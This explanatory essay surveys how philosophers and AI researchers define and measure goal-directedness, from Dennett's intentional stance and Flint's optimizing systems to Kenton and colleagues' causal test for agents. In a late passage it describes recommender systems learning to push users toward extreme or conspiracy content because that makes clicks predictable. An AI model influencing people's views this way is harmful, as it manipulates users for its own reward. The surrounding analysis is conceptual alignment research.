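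An observer who wants only evidence of a goal has an easier task, because no single test has to settle the matter. The salmon would spoil one trial but not a hundred. The cream is a poor explanation if the cat leaves when someone plugs the hole, or moves to another hole that smells of mice. If unusual shadows make the bird miss, an experimenter can remove them and see whether it kills. No change of circumstances will put the philosopher's stone in an alchemist's hands, but what the alchemist hears can change. An alchemist who leaves for Prague on a false rumor that somebody there has made gold gives good evidence of what they are looking for, like the walker who went to the wrong end of the road. But this reading attributes a belief to the alchemist, and Nagel wanted a definition that would also apply to systems without beliefs.

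Success can also leave the goal unclear, as with the torpedo that sinks a ship and ends up on the seabed. Freshwater plankton move up and down over the course of a day, which keeps the light around them fairly constant. According to Okasha, the philosopher Larry Wright held that constant light is the goal of this behavior, which experiments with artificial lamps can show, and that its biological function is a constant supply of oxygen. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely something like avoiding predators. In either case, a badly placed lamp could lead the plankton to keep the light constant and lose the benefit. So we can't tell from the benefit of a behavior which outcome an animal will maintain when circumstances change.

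### Persistence and plasticity in numbers

If persistence and plasticity come in degrees, it should be possible to measure them. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, did this at Duke University for bacteria and for a person. They defined persistence as

*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*),

where *N* is the number of moves, *G* is the number of moves toward the goal and *R* is the share of moves toward the goal that something moving at random would make. *P* is 0 for random movement and 1 if every move is toward the goal. Plasticity is

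*Q* = 1/*S*,

where *S* is the slope of the line that relates the length of the path to the starting distance. If starting one centimeter farther away adds one centimeter to the path, *Q* is 1. If it adds four, *Q* is 0.25.

The bacteria, *E. coli*, swam in a narrow channel with a chemical that attracts them concentrated at one end. They alternate straight runs with tumbles into random new directions, so they cannot steer directly toward the chemical, but their runs are longer when its concentration is rising. Lee and McShea used tracking data from another laboratory, divided the channel into bands and checked every half second whether each bacterium had moved up or down the gradient. In one typical band, 13,748 of 26,303 moves, or 52.3%, were up the gradient. Chance would give 50%, so *P* is 0.045. To measure plasticity, they drew a line across the channel, treated it as the goal and compared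 the paths of the bacteria that reached it.

In each of 40 runs, the person had to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate by moving one finger along a 17-by-9 grid of points, starting from the center. The edges of the plate and the rules of movement limited the possible moves, so Lee and McShea calculated *R* separately for each distance from the source. Between 3 and 4 grid units away, for example, 85 of 120 moves (71%) were toward the source, compared with an expected 44%, which gives a *P* of 0.48.

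| | Bacteria | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | About 0.04 in most of the channel | 0.39 to 0.48 within 4 units of the source, about as far as the person could feel the heat; 0.09 to 0.26 from 4 to 12 units |
| Plasticity | 0.71 and 0.50, for two different goal lines | 0.18 |

The bacteria had low persistence and high plasticity, and the person had the reverse. Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness has at least two partly independent components, much as there may be several kinds of intelligence. They make little of the difference between the species, since the two tasks were so unlike each other. The person was groping around with no information for much of the time. The plasticity of the bacteria is probably also somewhat too high. A bacterium that started far from the line and wandered was the least likely to reach it during the recording, and those that didn't reach it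 were left out. (Lee and McShea doubt that this biased the slope.)

These numbers measure how well a system reaches a goal that the observer has already chosen. Lee and McShea say that no score can by itself show that a system is goal-directed. For example, in a bowl of syrup, where it cannot overshoot, the marble would go straight to the bottom from everywhere and score a perfect 1 on both measures. Lee and McShea also measured plasticity toward a line that has no significance for the bacteria. Their experiment also poses a difficulty for Bedau's proposal, because *E. coli* cannot digest the chemical they were moving toward, so reaching it did them no good.

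### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint, an AI alignment researcher, returned to this idea in *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020). He defined an *optimizing system* as one that tends to evolve toward a small set of *target configurations* from any point in a larger *basin of attraction*, despite perturbations along the way. The wide basin corresponds to plasticity, and the resistance to perturbations corresponds to persistence. The two are closely related because, if the configuration includes everything that affects what happens next, a perturbation only moves the system to a new starting point. The system still tends toward the target unless the perturbation takes it out of the basin, as moving the frog in mid-strike does.

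One of Flint's examples is a short program that calculates the square root of 2. It starts with a guess *x* and repeatedly adjusts it slightly to make (*x*² − 2)² smaller. If someone overwrites the guess with 5 while the program is running, it still ends up at 1.414, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. Flint says that any starting number will do, but this isn't quite true of the code in the essay. A guess of −1 leads to −1.414, and a guess of 100 makes the program overshoot by more at every step.

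Flint describes optimizing systems by three properties. *Robustness* is the variety and size of the perturbations the system can absorb. *Duality* is how far the part that optimizes can be separated from the part it optimizes, such as a robot from the vase it moves. *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change could give the system a different target while leaving it just as robust.

On this view a ball in a valley is an optimizing system, though a weak one. It can withstand changes to its position and speed, but it would stop rolling if someone turned it into a cube. Adding a robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom lets the system overcome a barrier halfway down as well. The robot also adds weaknesses, since a change to a single memory cell might disable it.

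The definition does exclude some systems. Billiard balls come to rest in a different arrangement if someone moves one while they are rolling, and a satellite stays in its new orbit after a push. These exclusions help with Taylor's worry that any result could count as the goal. The wiki page *Defining optimization* raises the same worry about optimization. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but water already outside never goes back in, so the target set is no smaller than the basin.

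Rising entropy, the tendency of closed systems toward disorder, causes more difficulty. From almost any arrangement, the universe tends toward a nearly uniform gas, and few perturbations would change that. Flint replies that nearly all possible arrangements are nearly uniform gases, so the target set is almost as large as the basin and the universe is at most an extremely weak optimizing system. Entropy would also eventually turn a tree or a team of builders in a sealed chamber into gas. Flint suggests either assuming an outside source of power or applying the definition only up to some time *T*.

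The reply about the universe depends on which features one counts. A cup of coffee ends up at room temperature whether it starts at 5°C or 90°C, and does so again if someone reheats it. Its target is a single point in a wide basin if we measure temperature, but includes nearly everything if we count arrangements of molecules. The same is true of the ball, whose energy becomes random motion in the air and the ground as it comes to rest. By Liouville's theorem, a set of exact states of a closed classical system never shrinks as the system evolves, so if we counted the exact position and velocity of every particle, no closed system would have a target set smaller than its basin. Someone therefore has to choose which features to count, such as the position of the ball, and Flint offers no rule for choosing.

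### Which part has the goal

Flint deliberately defines optimization for a whole system, including whatever is being acted on. Yudkowsky's earlier definition started from an agent and measured how unlikely it was that an outcome the agent ranked so highly would arise by itself. Daniel Filan, another AI researcher, objected that this definition might make a person's liver an optimizer for money, since someone without a liver would soon stop earning. For Flint, the person and the economy together form an optimizing system. The liver is a necessary part of that system, but the optimizing can't be assigned to it alone, just as orbiting can't be assigned to a planet or its star alone.

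Removing parts therefore shows which ones the system needs, but not which one has the goal. Looking for the most delicate part works better for the robot and the vase, because the robot can cope with almost anything that happens to the vase but not with slight damage to its own circuits. It doesn't work for a tree, which can regrow from a stump. It is also hard to locate the goal in the tree's DNA, because nearly every cell has a copy, and a copy does nothing without the rest of the cell.

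Retargetability looks more promising, but being able to redirect a system by changing one part does not show that the goal is in that part. Changing a few memory cells might make the robot take the vase somewhere else. In another of Flint's examples, a team builds a house from a blueprint. Changing a few lines on the blueprint would make the team build a different house, though the blueprint itself does not have the goal of building one. Unlike the blueprint, which would stay the same, the builders would stop using nails if they learned that nails weakened the walls.

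## Attributing a goal because it predicts behavior

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) argued that a system has beliefs and desires if someone can reliably predict what it will do by assuming that it has them. Feedback theorists such as Rosenblueth and philosophers such as Nagel had instead looked for goals in the way a system works. Critics have argued that Dennett's view makes goals too easy to attribute.

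### Three ways to predict

Dennett distinguishes three strategies, or *stances*, for predicting behavior. Someone who takes the *physical stance* predicts what a thing will do from what it is made of and the laws of physics. A cook does roughly this when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the *design stance* ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will behave as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery, but the prediction fails if someone fills the clock with liquid helium.

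An observer who takes the *intentional stance* toward a system treats it as a rational agent. The observer works out what the system ought to believe and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act to get what it wants, given what it believes. The beliefs it ought to have are mostly truths that matter to it and that it has had a chance to learn.

Such predictions are often imprecise but still useful. A chess player usually can't tell which move an opponent will make, but only half a dozen or so of the many legal moves have any merit, and the opponent will probably choose one of those. The stance also helps predict the behavior of some things that nobody would call rational. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants the best path to the ground, so one can protect an underground pump by giving the lightning a better path.

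If the stance works on lightning, we need a reason not to apply it to everything. Dennett's test case is the lectern in his lecture room. We could suppose that the lectern believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with this belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett excludes the lectern because the attribution gives us no predictive power that we lacked. We already knew that it would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

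A goal is worth attributing to a system when it predicts what the system would do in cases the observer has not yet seen. If a lectern had the goal of staying where it is, it should try to return after someone pushes it into the corridor, but it stays in the corridor. The goal of being wherever somebody last put it fits this behavior, but adds nothing to what anyone who has moved furniture already knows. By contrast, someone who has only seen a dog reach its bowl through the kitchen door can use the dog's goal of getting to the bowl to predict that it will go around through the garden when the door is shut.

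### What the Martians would miss

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected by imagining Martians so good at physics that they can predict everything people do, particle by particle. They would need the intentional stance for people no more than an engineer needs it for a thermostat, so having a goal would seem to depend on how clever the observer is.

Dennett replies that adopting the stance is a choice, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. He argues that the Martians would miss something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict the exact motions of the broker's fingers on the phone. But this broker or another could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. Martians who did not see what these motions have in common would not understand what they were watching.

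In another of Dennett's examples, a Martian and an Earthling watch a woman answer the phone. She asks the caller, who is bringing the boss home to dinner within the hour, to pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating, among much else, that the car will slow at an intersection five miles away and so avoid a collision. If the traffic were different, the Martian would have to redo the calculation, while the Earthling's prediction would stay the same and would still probably come true. Dennett describes the patterns behind such predictions as "absorbing physical perturbations".

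The Martians could work through all the other cases one by one and make every prediction, but they would have no short way of stating those predictions. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) uses a picture made of dots to explain why a short statement matters. The picture has ten rows of ninety dots, and each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, forming five black bars. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits, but the rule "alternate ten black, ten white" is much shorter. If noise has changed nine of the dots, one can send the rule and a list of the exceptions, at about 10 bits each, and still save most of the 900 bits. If noise has made every dot equally likely to be black or white, the rule saves nothing.

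A pattern is real by this criterion if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Naming the picture "F" and sending that one letter doesn't count, because a system with a name for every possible picture of this size would need 2<sup>900</sup> names, and most of them would be about as long as the list of dots.

Attributing beliefs and desires to people similarly describes their behavior briefly, but there are exceptions because people forget things and aren't perfectly rational. Two different sets of beliefs and desires may sometimes predict someone's behavior equally well. Dennett holds that there is then no further fact about which set is right, and this is one possible answer to the question of what the crying baby wanted.

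Dennett is willing to grant a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold. But the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if attached to different equipment, so its "beliefs" are about temperature only because of what it is attached to. We could give it an eye that recognizes shivering people, the knowledge that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do without major changes, and so makes it clearer what its beliefs and desires are about. Dennett sees no point in this progression at which real beliefs suddenly begin.

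### Every behavior maximizes something

The lectern example has a mathematical counterpart. Economists and AI researchers often describe a rational agent as one that maximizes *expected utility*, the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. They support this with *coherence arguments*, which show that an agent that chooses in any other way can end up worse off by its own standards. Suppose someone will pay a cent to swap an apple for a banana, another cent to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for an apple. After all three swaps, they have an apple again and are three cents poorer. A highly capable AI should make few such mistakes, so it should look to us like a maximizer of expected utility. Some people conclude that it will pursue goals.

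Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, argues that this last step does not follow, because every policy maximizes a utility function over its own outputs. If *h* is everything that has happened so far and *a* is an action, that function is

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy would take action *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

A robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A" both maximize a function of this kind. Neither has a goal in the ordinary sense, and nobody can exploit either one the way they can exploit the fruit trader.

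One could even defend the fruit trader by saying that they enjoy going in circles. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* replies that being able to rationalize behavior as coherent does not make it coherent. This seems right if the trader really wanted fruit, but an observer who sees only the behavior needs some way to rule out that the trader enjoys going in circles.

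Counterfactuals alone don't rule out *U*. Its definition covers every history, so it would still fit even if the observer knew what the agent would do in every possible circumstance. But *U* can't be used to predict anything, because calculating it for a new history requires already knowing what the policy would do there.

The usual remedy is to restrict the goals an observer may attribute. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* (2021) draws on a literature review by Adam Shimi and colleagues, which found five properties that writers commonly associate with goal-directed systems. One is a restricted space of goals, without which the concept can become vacuous.

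A simple restriction is to let utility depend only on the state of the world, such as the square where the mouse on the icy floor ends up. The mouse that always turns right must then value both squares equally. When the ice usually lets it reach the side it chose, turning right is best only if it values the right-hand square at least as much as the left-hand one. When it knows that the ice usually carries it to the opposite side, turning right is best only if it values the left-hand square at least as much as the right-hand one.

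This restriction may exclude too much. Shah points out that utility functions over momentary states of the world can't capture everything we care about, and that we have no reason to assume an AI's utility function would take this form. A hiker, for example, may want to have walked up a mountain rather than taken the cable car, although a snapshot at the summit would look the same. A looser restriction would allow any goal but treat complicated ones as less likely. Shah expects an agent with an explicit utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function someone has written out has to be relatively simple.

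### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the physical and intentional stances into two competing hypotheses about a system. The *device* hypothesis is that the system follows a rule connecting inputs to outputs, such as "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating". The *agent* hypothesis is that it pursues a goal, such as "keep the room close to the setting". A thermostat is a borderline case because the two descriptions are about equally simple. A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why it falls along a parabola. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that simply reacts to the position on the board. The network's rule is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short.

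Each hypothesis covers many possibilities, so Orseau and colleagues average over them. Let *x* be the inputs and *y* the outputs that the observer has seen. The agent hypothesis gives these outputs the probability

*M*<sub>agent</sub> = Σ<sub>*u*</sub> *w*<sub>*u*</sub> π<sub>*u*</sub>(*y* | *x*),

where *u* is a goal, *w*<sub>*u*</sub> is its prior probability and π<sub>*u*</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that an agent with this goal would produce these outputs. The agent makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and a mistake with probability ε, and the calculation averages over all values of ε. *M*<sub>device</sub> is the corresponding average over rules. If both hypotheses start with a probability of one half, Bayes' rule gives

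*P*(agent | *x*, *y*) = *M*<sub>agent</sub> / (*M*<sub>agent</sub> + *M*<sub>device</sub>).

The prior over goals restricts which goals can be attributed. If there are only a few goals, each can have the same weight. If every computable goal is allowed, a goal whose shortest description is ℓ bits long can have the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight. A utility function tailored to a long series of random movements would have to contain the whole series, so it would have almost no weight. The goal of always twitching has a short description, but the rule "always twitch" is just as short, so attributing the goal has no advantage over stating the rule.

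One can turn any agent into a device by adding a program that works out the best action for a given goal. The device's description is longer only by the length of that program, so if the prior for devices ignores computing time, the agent hypothesis can never beat the device hypothesis by more than a fixed margin. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest a prior for devices that also takes computing time into account.

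They tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). Each possible goal is to reach one of the balloons, and each goal has a weight of 1/4. A device responds only to its last move and what is in the square ahead. That makes 24 situations with 4 possible moves in each, or more than 10<sup>14</sup> different rules, not counting random errors.

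In a simplified case, suppose the triangle already faces the red balloon and takes ten steps toward it along a corridor, with the other three balloons behind it. An agent that wants the red balloon would get all ten steps right with probability 1/11, averaged over all values of ε. Multiplying by the weight of that goal makes *M*<sub>agent</sub> about 1/44. A device would be in the same situation at each step, and if every mix of the four moves is equally likely beforehand, it would take ten steps straight ahead with probability 1/286. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore about 0.87. After only two steps, it would have been 0.53. If all four balloons had been behind the triangle, *M*<sub>agent</sub> would have been about 1 in 650,000, and the same ten steps would have been strong evidence of a device.

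The table gives some of Orseau and colleagues' results. The numbers are negative natural logarithms of *M*<sub>device</sub> and *M*<sub>agent</sub>, so the lower number indicates the favored hypothesis.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
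| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the magenta balloon, the difference is 6.85, or odds of about 940 to 1 in favor of an agent. The detour to the blue balloon still counts as the behavior of an agent, because a simple rule would be unlikely to reach a balloon that is so hard to get to. The random moves have a 92% probability of coming from a device, but this doesn't make the device hypothesis a good one. An observer who assumed that the four possible moves were always equally likely would have scored 138.63, better than either hypothesis.

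The result also depends on which goals are on the list. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one. If an agent can have only one goal, the device hypothesis wins by 64.49 to 92.14 (lower is better). Allowing the agent to change its goal occasionally improves the agent hypothesis's score to 30.30, so it wins instead. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the result a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. This is a weaker claim than Dennett's, because an attribution now succeeds only relative to a list of alternatives.

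In these experiments, the agent knows the map, so the observer infers only its goal. In most real cases, the observer has to attribute beliefs as well. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, attribute goals and beliefs together, as a *normative-epistemic state* that combines belief-like and desire-like features. They also define how this state should change as observations come in, a counterpart of Bayesian updating that they call *value-laden filtering* because it involves values as well as beliefs. They show that an observer may always attribute beliefs that update in this way to a system with unlimited powers of thought. If so, finding such an interpretation is not in itself a discovery about the system. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), uses coinduction, a mathematical method for reasoning about processes that may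 never end, such as a system's continuing exchange with its surroundings.

### Block's lookup table

A system might also behave exactly as if it had a goal while doing nothing that resembles pursuing one. Ned Block made a similar argument about intelligence in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He considered the view that being intelligent in conversation means being able to respond sensibly to any series of remarks, "whatever they may be". This view already includes counterfactuals, because it covers everything the other person might have said.

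Block then imagined a machine whose programmers have listed every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which the machine's replies make sense. To keep its personality consistent, they might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. It can respond sensibly to anything, but in Block's opinion it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since all the intelligence belongs to the programmers. He compared it to a man who played two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other.

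The same idea applies to goals. A table with a good move for every chess position would steer the game toward checkmate whatever the opponent did. Tables that give perfect play already exist for positions with seven pieces or fewer.

One reply to Block is that the conversation machine is impossible because it would have to store too many conversations. Block considers a rough estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of twenty words. If an hour's conversation has a hundred sentences, there are 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block answers that a definition of intelligence has to be right even about machines that are conceivable but can't be built. This is a fair objection to a definition, but it matters less to someone who wants evidence about a real machine. If a machine fits in a room and passes tests chosen at random from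 a set far too large for it to store all the answers, it must be doing something other than looking up answers.

Dennett made a similar point in 1978 in response to an early version of Block's paper. He proposed also requiring the system to avoid an exponential explosion, in which each additional step multiplies the resources it needs. Block replied that this concedes his main point, because the condition is about what happens inside the machine. He also thought the condition would exclude too little if the machine only had to postpone the explosion, because a table might do that for long enough to pass a reasonable test. Requiring the machine to avoid the explosion altogether would exclude too much, because human beings might not qualify.

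Another reply is that a table made for an hour's conversation would fail in the second hour. Block answers that programmers could make a table for a test of any given length, and that people can't go on talking forever either. But if the testers choose the length after the programmers have finished, they can choose one that the table doesn't cover. The same is true of perturbations. If a robot had a stored response to every situation on a list, an experimenter who used only that list couldn't tell it from a robot that works out what to do.

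*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. For goals, one can also accept that the chess table has one. "It wants to win" is a short and accurate description of what the table does, and on the approach of Orseau and colleagues, the table would probably count as an agent, as AlphaGo's network would. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* calls this *behavioral* goal-directedness. A system is *mechanistically* goal-directed if it contains a goal and a separate process that pursues it. For example, a program that solves mazes by searching and one that uses a collection of tricks may do equally well in every maze anyone has tried, but differently in a new one.

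The distinction matters most when circumstances change in a way nobody prepared for. If the rules of chess changed so that whoever gave checkmate lost, the table's moves would still lead to checkmate, but the people who made it would calculate a new table.

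## Agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions had other effects

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had other effects. By this definition, neither the rock that happens to fit a pipe nor the table of chess moves is an agent, because neither would behave differently if the world changed so that its behavior stopped working.

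The idea builds on Dennett's view that agents act for reasons. A firm charges a certain price because of how it expects that price to affect its profits. If customers became more sensitive to price and the firm found out, it would charge a different price.

Under this definition, experiments should reveal which part of a system makes the decisions and what the decisions are for, so nobody has to know either in advance. Flint's definition, by contrast, doesn't locate the agent within an optimizing system. The comparison of agents with devices requires a goal to describe the system more briefly than a rule does, so it helps little when the system makes a single choice between left and right.

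### Variables for events and variables for rules

Kenton and colleagues work through the definition with the mouse on the icy floor. The direction it chooses (D), the square where it ends up (X) and whether it gets the cheese (U) are *object-level variables*, because each describes something that happens on one occasion. Each of them has exactly one *mechanism variable*, which stands for the rule that produces it. A tilde marks the mechanisms:

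- D̃ is the mouse's policy
- X̃ is the probability *p* that the mouse ends up on the side it chose
- Ũ is the probability *q* that the cheese is on the right.

With *p* at 0.75 and *q* at 0.9, as before, going right gets the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%. For any *p* and *q*, the advantage of going right is

(2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1),

which here is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Moving the cheese so that *q* is 0.1 makes the advantage −0.4, which is why a mouse that learns of the move switches sides.

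A *mechanized causal graph* contains all six variables, with the arrows D → X → U and an arrow from each mechanism to its own variable. It also has the arrows X̃ → D̃ and Ũ → D̃, because the mouse's policy depends on how slippery the ice is and on where the cheese tends to be.

Arrows between mechanisms are unusual, because researchers who study causation often assume that mechanisms don't affect one another. For example, the law that relates altitude to air temperature is the same in flat countries as in mountainous ones. An agent's policy is an exception, because it depends on the mechanisms behind what happens after the agent acts. In this sense the arrows run backward in time, which is possible because the mouse has learned about the ice and the cheese from earlier trials.

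The mouse can respond only to changes it has a chance to learn about. An experimenter who moves the cheese in every trial changes a mechanism, and the effect will be visible in the mouse's results. If the experimenter instead waits until the mouse has finished learning and then, in one trial, puts the mouse on the left-hand square, this changes X in that trial but not the mouse's policy.

### Terminal edges

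A mouse that wants cheese responds to the ice as well as to the cheese. An experimenter can find out which of them it cares about for its own sake by changing a variable's mechanism so that the variable no longer depends on its causes, and letting the mouse learn of the change. Setting *q* to 0.5 makes U independent of X, because the mouse has an even chance of getting the cheese wherever it ends up. Setting *p* to 0.5 makes X independent of D, because the mouse has an even chance of ending up on either side whatever it chooses.

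Suppose that a mechanism Ṽ responds to another mechanism W̃. The arrow W̃ → Ṽ is a *terminal edge* if it meets two conditions:

1. Ṽ still responds to W̃ when the experimenter has cut off everything that W directly affects.
2. Ṽ no longer responds to W̃ when the experimenter has cut off everything that V directly affects.

The arrow from the cheese to the policy, Ũ → D̃, meets both conditions. The first holds because getting the cheese affects nothing else in the graph, so there are no effects to cut off. The second holds because when *p* is 0.5, the advantage of going right is 0 × (2*q* − 1) = 0 wherever the cheese is, so the mouse has no reason to respond when the cheese moves.

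The arrow from the ice to the policy, X̃ → D̃, fails the first condition. The mouse cares about its position only as a means of getting cheese. When *q* is 0.5, going right has no advantage however slippery the floor is, so the mouse ignores the ice.

The second condition distinguishes a response that has a purpose from one that doesn't. Without it, the method could wrongly classify wear and rust as decisions. For example, years of damp weather can warp a wooden door until it sticks even on dry days. The rule for when the door sticks has changed in response to the climate, but the door would have warped just as much if nobody ever needed to open it. The response therefore remains when sticking has no effects.

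### Finding an agent by experiment

The full procedure starts from a list of variables and no knowledge of which of them, if any, are decisions:

1. Take each pair of variables, object-level and mechanism alike. Hold all the others fixed, vary one of the pair and see whether the other changes. If it does, draw an arrow.
2. Check that each object-level variable has exactly one mechanism and that no arrow runs from an object-level variable to a mechanism. If this fails, stop.
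3. Test every arrow between mechanisms against the two conditions, and mark the terminal edges.
4. Label a variable a decision if a terminal edge points to its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge leaves its mechanism. All other variables are chance variables.
5. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal edges connect them.

The mouse example has six variables, so there are 30 ordered pairs to test. The only terminal edge runs from Ũ to D̃, so the direction is a decision, the cheese is the utility and the mouse's position is a chance variable. The result is a *game graph*, which shows what each agent decides and for what purpose.

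This would be slow for larger systems. In the simplest version of the procedure, ruling out an arrow between two variables means trying every combination of values for the others, and with 20 two-valued variables there are 262,144 combinations for each pair. In the discussion below his team's online summary, Zachary Kenton estimated that the computation grows with the square of the number of variables, which matches the growth in the number of pairs but not in the number of combinations. Faster methods exist for some kinds of graph. Kenton's co-author Tom Everitt replied that whether practical algorithms exist is almost irrelevant, because the main purpose of the research is to clarify concepts.

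### What the theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the true game graph if five assumptions hold:

- Each agent has at least one decision and one utility. Its decisions and utilities form a single connected group, with no connection to another agent's group.
- Agents always make the best choice for themselves, in every situation and after every change to the mechanisms, and expect other agents to do the same.
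- Agents break ties consistently. If several policies are equally good, an agent always picks the one that comes first in a fixed order.
- Terminal edges point only to the mechanisms of decisions.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way, and the agents can respond to the change.

The proof shows why most of these are necessary. For any decision, the experimenter can arrange the world so that one choice gives the agent a utility of 1 and another gives 0. The agent picks the choice with utility 1 and switches when the experimenter swaps the two utilities, so there is an arrow from the utility's mechanism to the agent's policy. The experimenter then disconnects the decision from everything it affects. All policies are now equally good, and because the agent breaks ties consistently, it stops responding to the swap, which makes the arrow a terminal edge.

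People don't always stop responding to their circumstances when their actions have no effect. Someone who knows that the button at a pedestrian crossing is disconnected may still press it more often when they are late. Because of this, the procedure would not count pressing the button as a decision, even at crossings where the button works.

The theorem also assumes that the system consists of ideal players and their goals. It shows that the procedure identifies every agent in such a system, with no false positives, but it does not show that any animal or program is such a system. A modeler who draws the graph from a system's design instead of from experiments has to assume how its agents choose, and *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) makes these rationality assumptions an explicit part of the graph.

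Finding a particular decision requires less than recovering the whole graph correctly. The list of variables has to include the agent's utility or a variable on the causal path to it, and this variable has to matter enough to the agent to shape its behavior. The experimenter must also be able to make a change that would alter the agent's best policy and that the agent can respond to. Under these weaker conditions, the procedure may also label some variables as decisions when they are not.

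### Thermostats and trained policies

A thermostat wired to a cooler still follows its old rule, so it is not an agent on its own. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would probably have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider the thermostat and the process that created it to be an agent together.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a program by rewarding it for what it does. The learned policy is usually frozen after training, so it no longer changes. A frozen policy that has learned to press a lever for points will keep pressing even if the lever starts to take points away, so under this definition it is generally not an agent. The training process is an agent, because training in the changed environment would produce a different policy. Everitt extended this reasoning to spinal reflexes, which would be different if humans had evolved in a different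 world.

| System | When its actions have other effects | With the process that made it |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Keeps its rule | Designers would have built a different one |
| Frozen learned policy | Keeps its rule | Retraining gives a different policy |
| Spinal reflex | Stays the same | Evolution would have produced a different one |
| Informed human | Changes what they do | Not needed |

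The causal definition and the feedback view classify some systems differently. A thermostat works by negative feedback, but on its own it fails the causal definition. The mouse on the ice makes a single move and receives no signal while making it, yet it is an agent under the causal definition because it would move differently if the ice or the cheese changed. The people in Powers's tracking experiments who learned to cope with a stick that worked backward would qualify under both views.

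A drawback of including the process of creation is that whether a system counts as an agent then depends on its history. Suppose one rock fell into a pipe, and a mason cut another to the same shape to block a second pipe. The second rock and the mason together count as an agent, because the mason would have cut a larger rock for a larger pipe, but nobody could discover this by experimenting on the rocks. Nobody can rerun human evolution either. Trained policies are easier to investigate, because developers can change the environment, repeat the training and compare the results.

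Systems that are no longer being trained but can still take in new information are harder to classify. If someone tells a language model in its instructions that a button now deletes files instead of saving them, the model might avoid the button without being retrained. Its policy arguably hasn't changed, because it always had the rule of acting on what it reads, but a person who hears that the heater now cools may also be following a rule they already had. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any policy can count as adaptive, because its output changes with its input, or as fixed, because the same input always produces the same output. To treat the person and the language model alike, one has to decide whether such news is another observation or a way of informing the system that a mechanism has changed.

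### A recommender and a pair of cooperating programs

Kenton and colleagues used the method to correct earlier analyses of AI systems, including one of systems that recommend content. Such a system may nudge people toward extreme views because these make their clicks easier to predict. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. The model describes the user's opinions before the recommendation, so the system seems to gain nothing by changing them. Everitt and colleagues concluded from the game graph that it had no incentive to change them.

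Whether this is right depends on where the model came from. Suppose developers trained it on past clicks, and people who watched videos about a conspiracy theory went on to click on more of them. The model will predict many clicks for such videos, and the recommender will learn to show them. If the videos had put people off, the model would have predicted fewer clicks and the recommender would have learned to show something else. Its policy therefore responds to how recommendations change people. Kenton and colleagues take this as a sign that the recommender influences people in a goal-directed way.

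That last step is open to doubt, since the system's score for a recommendation doesn't depend on whether that user's opinion changes. But the system would have behaved differently if people had reacted differently, so the influence isn't a coincidence. This dependence disappears if the developers obtain their predictions in a way that doesn't reflect how recommendations change people. The two versions have the same game graph and differ only in the arrows between mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues conclude that analyzing incentives with the game graph is reliable only when no mechanism other than a policy responds to another mechanism.

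The other analysis concerned a common two-part design in reinforcement learning. A *critic* estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an *actor* uses these estimates to choose an action. The action changes the state of the world, which determines the reward. For example, if the critic's estimates are 3 for going left and 5 for going right, the actor goes right. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the chosen action, here 5. The critic's utility is minus its squared error, so if the actual reward is 4, the critic's utility is −(4 − 5)² = −1.

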